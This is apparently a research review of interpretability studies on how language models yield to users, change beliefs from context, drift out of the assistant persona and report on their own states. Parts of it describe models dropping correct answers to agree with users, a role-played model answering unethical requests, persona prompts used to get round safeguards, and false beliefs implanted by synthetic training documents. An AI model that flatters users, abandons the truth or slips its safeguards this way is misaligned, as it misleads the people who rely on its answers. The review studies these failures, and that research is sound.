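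In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models of similar size multiple-choice exam questions, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer was always wrong. The models chose it 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% by model. These figures include questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often a model abandoned something it knew.

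In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed no clear preference in the early layers. When the user gave no opinion, the correct answer pulled ahead in roughly layers 16 to 19. When the user gave a wrong opinion, the user's answer pulled ahead instead, and the correct answer never had a strong lead. Despite the paper's title, the model doesn't seem to have reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. But the logit lens detects only answers in a form ready for output, so the correct answer could have been present in some other form.

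Wang and colleagues then used patching, which means copying an activation from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Copying from the run without an opinion reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying the other way raised it to 47%. They patched layer 32, the model's last. Activations there largely determine the output, whatever caused them, so the test can't show where the opinion took effect.

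Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, patched every layer. They kept only science questions that a model answered correctly alone and wrongly after hearing the user's opinion. At each layer $l$, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the run without an opinion, and measured how much of the original preference came back:

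$$R(l)=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l)-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the user's answer. If $\Delta$ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching, then $R$ is 0.5, which means that patching reversed half of the drop in $\Delta$.

In Llama 3.1 8B, $R$ began to rise around layer 12. For comparison, the researchers swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter without anyone expressing an opinion. Patching those runs had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer. The opinion therefore influenced the model several layers before it had picked any answer.

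Much of this influence passed through a few attention heads. In Llama, replacing the output of four heads cut the sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%. The rate started at 100% because the researchers had kept only questions where the model gave way. Mostly the same heads mattered when the questions had no lettered options, when the user objected in a second turn, and when the user described an answer without naming it, for instance by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". More heads were involved in Mistral and Gemma.

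Chen and colleagues tested whether these heads carry the wrong answer itself by copying their output into a run on an unrelated question. This raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as copying from the heads that retrieve answers did. They conclude that the early heads mainly carry a reference to the option the user prefers, and that this reference makes sense only within its own prompt. The result supports separate tracking followed by answer revision, in which the model registers the user's preference and then retrieves a different answer because of it.

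"Are you sure?" seems to work differently. The question offers no alternative answer, and only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as in the previous case. Several of the heads that mattered only for this kind of doubt strongly encoded the original, correct answer after the user's message, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. A model that changes its answer after such a question may therefore still encode the original one, which is closer to output override.

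The two kinds of yielding also seem to have different origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Every base model, before any training as an assistant, deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models mostly did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint with later training did. Chen and colleagues likewise found most of Llama's opinion heads in its base version, though the ten strongest had less than half the effect there.

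*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traces a related change, in which a model adopts a wrong answer after reading a passage that argues for it. Because the passage contains arguments, yielding to it is not always sycophancy. In Llama 3, one attention head in layer 17 mostly copies whichever option it attends to. Restoring only where that head attended raised the probability of the correct answer by 42.1 percentage points, compared with 47.3 for restoring its whole output. The passage therefore worked largely by redirecting attention from one option to another. When persuasion succeeded, the head's output jumped from the region for the correct option to the region for the wrong one, which is a change of choice rather than a gradual loss of confidence.

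Probes applied just before this head could still distinguish the correct option from the promoted one. The model may have retained the fact, or the probes may have detected only which option the passage promoted.

### Does the model still register the error?

Pandey (2026) argues for output override in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. In twelve open models, he ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between wrong and right user opinions, and again by how much it differed between false and true statements. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. When he silenced the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

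The heads clearly help this model resist a wrong opinion, but it is less clear that they register the error when the model gives way. The ranking averages over all the prompts, and Gemma resisted most of the wrong opinions, so the signal could be strong in those cases and weak when the model gave way. A direct test would measure the signal only in conversations where the model gave way. The evidence that factual knowledge survives is also uneven. Qwen3 8B scored 50% on a true-or-false task both before and after, which is no better than guessing.

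Pandey's results suggest that agreement on facts differs from agreement on matters of opinion. Agreement on contested claims used many of the same heads as agreement on factual errors, but along a direction nearly at right angles. He also compared two versions of Llama 70B that differ only in their later training. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the overlap between the two rankings changed little, from 57 of the 72 top heads to 51. Training can apparently make a model give way far less often while leaving most of these shared heads in place.

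Shapira and colleagues favour the explanation that the model revises its answer rather than hiding its real one. They told four commercial models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. A model that was hiding its real answer to please the user should have given that answer when only the grader would see it. However, they also told the models in both cases that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have discouraged the models from pleasing the user even when the user would see the answer.

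They also looked inside two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Using only examples of sycophancy, they selected 1,000 weights and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer corrections from textbooks, experts and tools, including corrections that were right. When the researchers repeated the selection using only reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. So giving way to a user depends partly on the same weights as ordinary learning from context. This makes answer revision more plausible, but it doesn't show what happened to the old answer. A model could also detect that a claim conflicts with what it learned in training and revise its answer anyway, in which case Pandey and Shapira's team would both be partly right.

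*Not Just RLHF* (2026) describes probes that were trained on ordinary prompts to read which of four options a model favours, then frozen. When a "jury" of other speakers endorsed a wrong option, the model gave way on at least 97.75% of questions. The last layer's probe found the correct answer at most 1.5% of the time, far below the 25% expected by chance, so it was reading a different answer and had not merely stopped working. When a single user asserted a wrong answer, the model gave way on 44% of questions and the probe was right on 35.5%. If the model kept the correct answer on the other 56%, the probe missed it on at least a fifth of all questions. A reversal at the last layer also can't distinguish revision from override, because that layer is so close to the output.

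### Sentences that lean toward the user

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the point in a model's written reasoning where it starts to side with the user. In each conversation, a user shared a worry or personal stake, then asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and kept only questions that a model usually answered correctly without the conversation.

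To find the sentences that mattered, he let the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. If $a(s_{1:k})$ is the share of correct final answers after sentence $k$, the importance of that sentence is

$$\text{Imp}(s_k)=a(s_{1:k-1})-a(s_{1:k}).$$

If 16 of 20 completions are correct before the sentence and 5 of 20 after it, its importance is 0.55. Duszenko calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. In one conversation, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami. The model was reasoning toward the correct answer (earthquakes and volcanoes) until it wrote a sentence that mentioned the tsunami and favored the user's answer (tidal waves and sedimentation).

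The anchors do not always mark a lasting commitment. Duszenko found 1,462 of them in the Llama-based model, but his other figures imply that only about 140 responses contained any, an average of roughly ten per response. Accuracy can't fall by 50 points ten times in one response unless it recovers in between.

He then used the activation at the end of each sentence in a regression and a probe. The regression predicted how far the model leaned toward the user's answer, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in this lean that the regression, here a small neural network, accounts for. The probe classified sentences as anchors, and he compared it with a classifier that used only word counts from the text. For this comparison he lowered the importance threshold to 0.2.

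| Model | $R^2$ for the lean | Probe accuracy | Text-only accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.742 | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 0.577 | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.541 | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.482 | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 |

The $R^2$ values show that the lean can be read, but not that it contains anything beyond what is in the text. Duszenko measured the lean by adding "the answer is" and each option to the unfinished reasoning, so the target came from the same model processing the same words. He ran a text-only baseline for the classifier, but not for these $R^2$ values. A linear regression did much worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.456 for the Llama-based model and 0.140 for Falcon.

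Duszenko interprets the 15.2-point lead as evidence of an internal shift that the text doesn't reveal. The lead is weak evidence for this, because word counts ignore word order and don't show whether a claim about volcanoes is true, whereas the activation reflects the whole conversation, including the user's suggestion and the model's knowledge of geology. Another language model reading the full conversation would be a much stronger baseline and might close the gap. The paper also describes balancing the test splits by sentence type, but not keeping each conversation within a single split. If sentences from one response appeared in both training and test data, the probe could have done well by recognising the conversation.

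A probe could beat every text-only baseline just because the activations contain something those baselines missed, such as how hard the question is. To show that the user caused a shift, a researcher could place the same reasoning sentence after two conversations that differ only in which answer the user suggested. Any difference in the lean the probe predicts would then have to come from the suggestion. The size of that difference would be more informative than the probe's lead over word counts.

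A probe that does worse than a text-only baseline doesn't rule out a shift either. Falcon-H1R combines attention with a second kind of memory, and Duszenko suggests that the information is in that second memory, where his probe could not reach it. But his account of the layers is inconsistent, because he describes probes at layer 34 as performing at chance and also reports 79.3% accuracy at that layer for separating sycophantic anchors from sentences that commit the model to the correct answer. A simpler explanation is that Falcon's wording shows which sentences are anchors and that a linear probe is poorly suited to reading the rest of the information.

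### Three kinds of agreement, or three prompts?

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied the social side of sycophancy, proposing that a model can agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They wrote a character description for each motive and a fourth for a balanced, honest person. They paired all four with 948 situations involving social pressure and had the model, Gemma 2 9B, reply in character. In one situation, a respected doctor praises a patient who privately doubts her treatment.

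Linear probes identified the description in use with 100% accuracy from layer 14, the earliest layer Jain and colleagues examined. A language model that read only the replies, and chose among five descriptions including a strongly anti-sycophantic one, was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It identified the conflict-avoiding replies only 18.7% of the time and usually labelled them as warm. The researchers conclude that the modes are distinct inside the model even when the behaviour looks similar.

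The prompts could entirely explain the separation. Each mode had one fixed description that appeared in both the training and test data. The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and attention can carry traces of the description to that token. A text classifier given the same prompts would also score 100%, perhaps from a single distinctive word. The judge's score of 57.8% can't serve as a baseline for the probe, because the judge saw the replies and not the prompts.

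Jain and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a control with 80 new scenarios that contained no character description. A new probe still separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18, where chance is 33%, so the descriptions are not necessary for telling the modes apart. But the scenarios differ in content by design. Warmth scenarios involve a vulnerable person who needs reassurance, approval scenarios offer a promotion or recognition, and conflict-avoidance scenarios feature someone hostile. Word counts might separate these too, and the researchers report no text-only baseline for them.

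Their transfer test is more informative. At layer 18, the probe trained with descriptions was right only 35% of the time on the new scenarios, which is close to chance. After the researchers rescaled each set of activations to have the same average and spread, accuracy rose to 58.3%, and reached 81.7% at layer 22. So the two sets of activations have something in common, but much of what the original probe used was specific to the descriptions.

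A better control would describe each mode in several different wordings and test the probe on wordings it had not seen. For the scenarios, a researcher could change only the sentence that gives the motive, keeping the people, the topic and the disputed claim the same, and then compare the probe with a classifier that reads the text. If the probe still did better, the model would represent the kind of pressure it is under independently of particular words. That would support separate tracking, but it would not show that the model changed its view of any fact, since in most of these situations it has no earlier answer to abandon.

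### Reading the answer and the state together

A researcher who measures both the reply and a chosen internal quantity, such as the truth margin minus its change in a control conversation, can get four results. Each has an obvious reading and at least one rival:

| Answer | Internal quantity | Obvious reading | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The model revised its answer | Role-play, or a probe that follows the expected answer |
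| Changed | Unchanged | Surface responsiveness | The probe reads a fact the model no longer uses, or the change is in another quantity |
| Unchanged | Changed | The user moved the model, but not far enough to change its answer | The probe's readings drifted |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The user had no effect | The measurement was too insensitive |

If the answer and the probed quantity both change, a reversal in only the last few layers may just reflect the model preparing to output the new answer. A reversal that begins before the model retrieves an answer is better evidence of revision. If the answer changes but the quantity doesn't, the natural conclusion is output override, but the probe may only be decoding facts that the model no longer treats as true, as it may have done on opposite day.

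Studies that count only reversed answers can easily miss a change in the quantity alone. Suppose a user's remark lowers the truth margin from 6 to 1. The model still answers no, but a second remark might now be enough to change its answer. The probe can also produce this pattern, as when Tran's probe gave rising scores to wrong answers that the model had repeated.

If neither the model's internal state nor its reply changes, the model may have weighed the user's opinion correctly, or it may respond to very little. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a reliable source made the same suggestion, Sonnet adopted it 98% of the time but Opus only 27%, so Opus's apparent robustness to users may partly reflect a weak response to any suggestion. To tell good judgment from stubbornness, a researcher also has to test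 how the model responds to good evidence.

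## Testing whether the changed state is used and whether it lasts

Suppose the truth margin for sound in a vacuum falls more after the user's objection than in any control conversation. The probe has decoded a change, but the model may not use the information behind it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives several reasons. The probe may rely on something that is only correlated with the property, such as word frequency. Later layers may ignore the information. A complex enough probe can also do well by fitting noise.

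*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model had to name one of about 50 candidate values and named the wrong one. In one setting, a probe on the last layer still found the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The correct value had reached the last layer, but the model's output stage scored a different value higher.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a true-or-false probe on Gemma 2 9B. It broke the probe down into sparse autoencoder features and ranked them by how closely they lined up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features important to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Deleting the same number of features important only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting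 random features flipped 1%. The probe's weights alone therefore couldn't show which features the model used.

A model can encode a signal that looks like the cause of an update without using it. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied vectors that summarise what a model has picked up from examples. These vectors encoded how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and editing that information changed which structures the model preferred. The vectors also encoded error signals that could have driven learning from the examples, but the model did not use these signals when it produced sentences.

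### Five tests and what they mean

Five tests go beyond decoding. In an ordinary chat the weights are fixed, which limits what each result can mean:

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does setting the quantity back to its old value restore the old answer? | The answer depends on that quantity | The model doesn't use it here, or has the same information elsewhere |
| Do answers to other questions that depend on the claim change too? | The model can apply the change beyond the original question | The change is tied to that question or task |
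| Does the new answer survive a challenge? | The earlier context outweighs the challenge | The challenge outweighs it, as evidence or as pressure |
| Is the change still there after talk about something else? | The model computes it again from the earlier text | Recent text affects the state more than the argument does |
| Does deleting the objection remove the change? | The change depended on that text | Later text, such as the model's own agreement, is enough to sustain it |

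Even a change that passes every test is one that the model keeps recomputing from the conversation.

### Setting the quantity back

A researcher can intervene on the state by steering it along a chosen direction, patching in an activation from before the change, or removing the relevant part. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) studies the direction that controls which language a model writes in. It removes that part of the state by setting the coordinate along the direction to its average value. It also compares steering with pushes of equal size in random directions. The activations have 2,048 coordinates, so a random direction is typically nearly perpendicular to the chosen one, with a cosine of about 0.02. If random pushes change the answer as often as pushes along the chosen direction, the model is reacting to the disturbance rather than the property.

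In the vacuum conversation, the researcher would move the truth score back to its value before the objection. If the model then answers no, its answer depends on something along that direction. A much larger push is harder to interpret, because it might force a "no" even if the objection had changed the answer through some other part of the network. The researcher also has to check what the push does at that point in the conversation, since Lampinen and colleagues found a push whose effect reversed after the chakras conversation.

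### Words that rearrange themselves into a grid

Most experiments on persuasion start with facts already covered in the model's training. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) used an artificial task to test whether a context can create a new internal structure. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid, then listed the words visited on a random walk between neighbours. Llama 3.1 8B was given only this list and had to continue it with a grid neighbour of the last word.

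The researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. With enough context, the words formed a recognisable grid, although their ordinary meanings would not arrange them that way.

They measured the match with Dirichlet energy. If $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 when words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise, the energy is

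$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2.$$

The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. For example, three words in a line, a–b–c, might have single-coordinate activations of 0, 1 and 2. The squared distances between neighbours are then 1 and 1, and the energy is 4 because the sum counts each pair twice. If b and c swap activations, the squared distances are 4 and 1 and the energy is 10.

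The energy is also zero if all the words have the same activation, so zero energy alone isn't evidence of a grid. One remedy is to divide the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, whether or not they are neighbours. In the example, that sum is 12 for both arrangements, so the normalised energies are 0.33 and 0.83.

As the walk got longer, the energy fell to its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise steeply. This suggests that the internal structure forms before the model starts predicting correctly.

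Park and colleagues also tried a context that contradicted what the model had learned in training. They arranged the days of the week in a ring in a scrambled order. The two main directions of variation in the activations still showed the ordinary order of the week, while the third and fourth showed the scrambled one. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the scrambled order. An old structure can therefore remain in the activations, and even be the more prominent one, while the model's predictions follow a new one. A probe that finds the original facts about sound after an argument may be detecting a leftover structure of this kind.

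A preliminary causal test supports the idea that the model uses the grid. Park and colleagues moved the last word's activation along the two or three main directions to the position of a different word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time with two directions and 68% with three, compared with 17% without the move and 16% with a random vector. They conclude that these directions have some effect on the predictions but don't fully explain them.

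### A map or a habit of copying?

Arditi (2026) proposed a simpler explanation, in which the model has no map. Some attention heads attend to earlier appearances of the current word and copy the word that followed. In a random walk, that word is always a neighbour of the current one. These heads could therefore produce correct predictions from local transitions alone, and the grid in the activations would be a by-product.

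Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues tested this in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) with walks over a grid and a ring. When they mixed the two equally, using the same 16 words for both, both shapes appeared in the model's activations, along perpendicular directions. They argue that copying alone would have produced a blend of the two.

They also replaced the activation at the last word of a ring walk with one from a grid walk that ended on the same word. In the late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours. For a less drastic test, they steered with the average difference between grid and ring activations. This recovered 0.449 of the difference in preference between the two contexts, while random vectors of the same length and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

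The steering result is more convincing than the patching result, because patching so late in the network transfers the prediction however the model produced it. The researchers point out that patching also raised the probability of neighbours that had never appeared side by side in the ring walk. But those pairs had almost certainly appeared in the grid walk that supplied the activation, since it was 1,400 tokens long and the grid has only 24 connections. Steering worked less well for such pairs. The normalised energy for the ring also rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew, instead of falling, although the ring became clearer in the plots. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the overall structure probably work together.

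### When a new task needs the map

A model that uses the grid to continue a walk may be unable to use it for anything else. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation inert in a given context if it can be decoded there but plays no causal role in the response. They call it flexibly deployable if the model can also use it outside the context that produced it. They tested three Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 13B on grids of 16 or 25 words and on lines of the same lengths.

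Their first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, with only a few formatting tokens between the walk's last word and the answer. Over 1,000 random assignments of words, the models reliably chose a valid neighbour in the first condition and struggled in the second.

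The internal map was about as good in the user's message, where the models failed, as in the other condition, and if anything slightly better. Dirichlet energy was about the same in both conditions, and so was the correlation between distances in the activations and distances on the grid. Lengthening the walk to 1,500 tokens did not help. Copying may explain the failure, because a head that matches the current token to its earlier appearances finds nothing useful when that token is formatting.

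The second experiment gave the models a new task. After the walk, they saw up to ten examples of a hidden rule, such as "name the word two steps down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was low across all the models and layouts, with the best results, about 40%, on the four-by-four grid.

Even a model that scores 40% may be making little use of the grid, because simple shortcuts can get a third of the answers right. Lepori and colleagues calculate that for the rule "one step down", guessing any neighbour seen in the walk would be right 33.3% of the time on that grid. For "two steps down", a model could use a different shortcut. The grid has eight such pairs, which use each of the 16 words once. Six examples and the question take up 13 words, so picking one of the three unused words at random would also be right a third of the time.

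The models could learn the rule itself. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates outright, some of them exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid. Lepori and colleagues then compared the activations of the same words in the walk and in the examples, and found that the grid was less accurate in the examples. So part of the problem may be that the map doesn't fully carry over to later uses of the words. They did not intervene on the activations, so their results can't separate this failure from one where the map is present but the models don't use it.

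Four reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, could write out their reasoning before answering and did better, but only on lines. Some of them reached fair accuracy there on one-step and two-step rules, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid, so they could also infer the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size.

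Written reasoning did not consistently help. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse when its reasoning was limited to 128 tokens, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning at all. All four models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

If persuasion works like this, the truth margin could reverse on direct questions about sound in a vacuum while the model keeps using the old fact elsewhere. A researcher could check this by asking the model to plan the audio equipment for a spacewalk, without mentioning the argument.

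### From stated beliefs to actions

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues applied this kind of check to conversations and long texts. They asked a model for its view before and after it debated, faced persuasion, read or did research. They also had it choose an action that implied a view, by naming the action or calling a tool. For example, a model that supports veganism might pick a vegan restaurant.

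The debates lasted ten rounds and covered moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests. The reading consisted of up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, followed by questions on policies such as gun control. These are some of the results:

| Model and context | Stated views that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
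| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |

In conversations where one model tried to persuade another, stated views mostly changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions more often than its stated views. A model's words can therefore be a poor guide to what it will do, since either can change without the other.

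Some of the changes may reflect inconsistency rather than persuasion. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated views after reading the texts, but the net movement towards the texts' politics was only 7.2 percentage points for conservative texts and 1.4 for progressive ones, so many changes must have cancelled out. The main comparison also has no neutral control of the same length.

Actions are better evidence than stated views because they require the model to apply the change to a new task. But they are still outputs, and a model would choose matching tools whether it had revised its view or was only playing the side it took in a debate. Geng and colleagues note that people's statements and behaviour can also differ from their underlying beliefs, and they leave internal representations to later work. Adding a truth probe to their tool-choice test, then steering the probed quantity back to its earlier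 value, would show whether the actions depend on that quantity.

### Does the belief survive a challenge?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a set of tests for what they call belief depth. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and asked how far the model treated them like facts it had learned in training. The tests cover three things:

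- **Generality.** The model writes code for a smart oven, answers questions about safety in commercial bakeries, or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. Each task depends on the baking temperature without asking about it.
- **Robustness.** The model has to answer from first principles, find errors in a text that contains the false fact, or defend its view over four turns against another model.
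- **Internal representation.** Probes test whether the false fact looks like a true statement in the activations.

The researchers implanted 24 facts in three ways. They put the most convincing of 20 system prompts in the context, edited specific weights, or trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true. Using a system prompt is closest to an ordinary conversation because it leaves the weights unchanged.

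Prompting did well on generality. The model used the false facts in its work and in indirect reasoning, except for the most blatantly false ones, such as a false law of gravity. A standard truth probe also scored most prompted falsehoods as true and the corresponding true facts as false. But when challenged, the prompted model often abandoned the false facts. Beliefs produced by training on documents mostly survived challenges, again except for the blatantly false ones. Editing weights did poorly on all these tests.

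So a model can abandon a belief under pressure even when a truth probe has reversed and the model has used the belief correctly in new tasks. Slocum and colleagues infer that the model's underlying belief never changed. That is plausible, but when the weights are fixed, a challenge also adds new context, and a model that responds to evidence should sometimes change its answer. It may also change its answer out of sycophancy. A fairer test would challenge true beliefs just as hard. Sturgeon and colleagues did this and found that role-playing models defended true claims far more often than the character's false ones.

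Even the trained beliefs were not consistent across tasks. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. We would expect this from Batson's comparison with a book, since different tasks can draw on different mechanisms.

The researchers also trained stricter probes on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, searching for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, except the most plausible ones implanted through documents. But a difference in the activations doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods. One such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words for surprise.

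The same false sentence in a prompt can have different internal effects, depending on how the model was trained. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents, each preceded by a matching fact in a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag. They counted a response as belief if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. The rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The original model's rate was low partly because responses that named the prompt as their source didn't count, whether or not the model accepted the fact.

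A Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, estimates how an activation in a middle layer will affect the final output. Under this lens, words such as "false" and "incorrect" became more prominent when the original model processed a false fact from the tag, but not when the trained model did. However, the trained model was easier to argue out of a false fact than a model trained on documents about that one fact. A belief may therefore give way even when the lens shows no signs of doubt.

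### Drifting away from the Assistant and back

Geng and colleagues measured shifts immediately after the context ended, so their results don't show how long the shifts last. The best evidence about the effect of changing the subject concerns the character the model plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as they played 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester. The assistant axis is the model's average activation as its ordinary self minus its average across the characters. Marks and colleagues cite this direction as evidence of movement between characters.

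The researchers then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics, with another model as the user. Help with coding and writing kept the models near the Assistant end. Conversations that resembled therapy, or in which the user pressed the model about its own nature, moved them steadily away from it.

The content of the latest user message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and less on its previous position. Successive messages in a conversation tend to be alike, though, so a steady position could also reflect the history they share.

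In one conversation, the user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. Its activations moved far from the Assistant end, and it answered unethical requests. The user then changed the subject to ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After several of these, the activations returned to the normal range, although the original instruction was still in the context. The change had weakened but not disappeared entirely. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, whereas it had consistently answered the earlier harmful requests.

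To test whether movement along the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, they changed each activation $h$ to

$$h-v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0).$$

With $\tau=3$, capping raises an activation at position 1 to 3 and leaves one at position 5 unchanged, so it acts only when the model drifts too far. The researchers capped activations in eight layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama, and set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of positions in their recordings of the Assistant and the characters.

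Capping made the model give fewer harmful responses when given 1,100 prompts that used a character to get round its safeguards. The reduction was nearly 60% according to the paper and roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The researchers chose the layers and threshold that did best on these same measures, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

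They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong, with the same user messages and the cap in place. In one, a user had become convinced they were awakening an AI, and Qwen had told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." With the cap, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. This is good evidence that the harmful replies depended on movement along the axis. Capping along unrelated directions would show how specific the effect is.

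Position on the axis doesn't fully determine behaviour. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers. The threshold also depends on the setting, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that caps calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal position in some language is below the English threshold, the cap would alter its activations even when it had not drifted.

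A researcher could cap the assistant axis to test whether the truth margin fell in the vacuum conversation because the model drifted along that axis towards a more compliant character. If the margin still fell with the axis capped, that drift could not be the reason. If the margin stopped falling, the drift probably was the reason.

### Removing the cause

Deleting the objection and everything after it is uninformative in an ordinary transformer, because the model then computes the same activations it did before the objection.

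Deleting only the objection and keeping the model's reply, "You have changed my mind," is more useful. If the truth margin recovers, the change depended on the user's argument. If the margin stays low, the model's own statement is enough to sustain the change.

The researcher can make this deletion either by recomputing all later activations from the edited text, or by keeping the stored activations and stopping new tokens from attending to the objection. The stored activations already contain information from the objection. If the change survives only when the researcher keeps them, the activations at the tokens after the objection contain information that is not in the wording of those tokens.

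In a related test on reading, Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to the topic of each political question. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its view in 90% of cases, both with the full text and with 200 sentences masked. They conclude that the shifts came more from the broader framing of the texts than from specific information about the topic.

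But when they gave Grok 4 only the 200 most relevant sentences, it again changed its view in 90% of cases. Either part of the text was enough on its own, so a part may have influenced the model even if deleting it makes no difference. The same could happen in a conversation if the user makes the same point twice.

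## Asking the model whether it has changed

A user who wants to know whether an argument changed the model can ask it. Suppose the model in the vacuum conversation replies, "That shifted something in me." This reply alone is weak evidence of a change, because training text contains many such phrases. The model can also infer that its answer changed by reading its earlier "no" and later "yes" in the context, as any reader could.

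*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets four conditions for a model's report about its internal state to count as introspection. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that describes itself as a transformer is accurate, but may only be repeating its training. Third, the state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. Fourth, the model must register that it is in the state before reporting it, not merely become more likely to produce some word. Lindsey does not demonstrate this last condition directly. The second condition suggests measuring the state independently, or changing it while keeping the visible text the same, and checking whether the report changes with it.

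### Ratings that follow the question

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes to measure four internal states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then followed each model through 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9 in a copy of the conversation that they then discarded.

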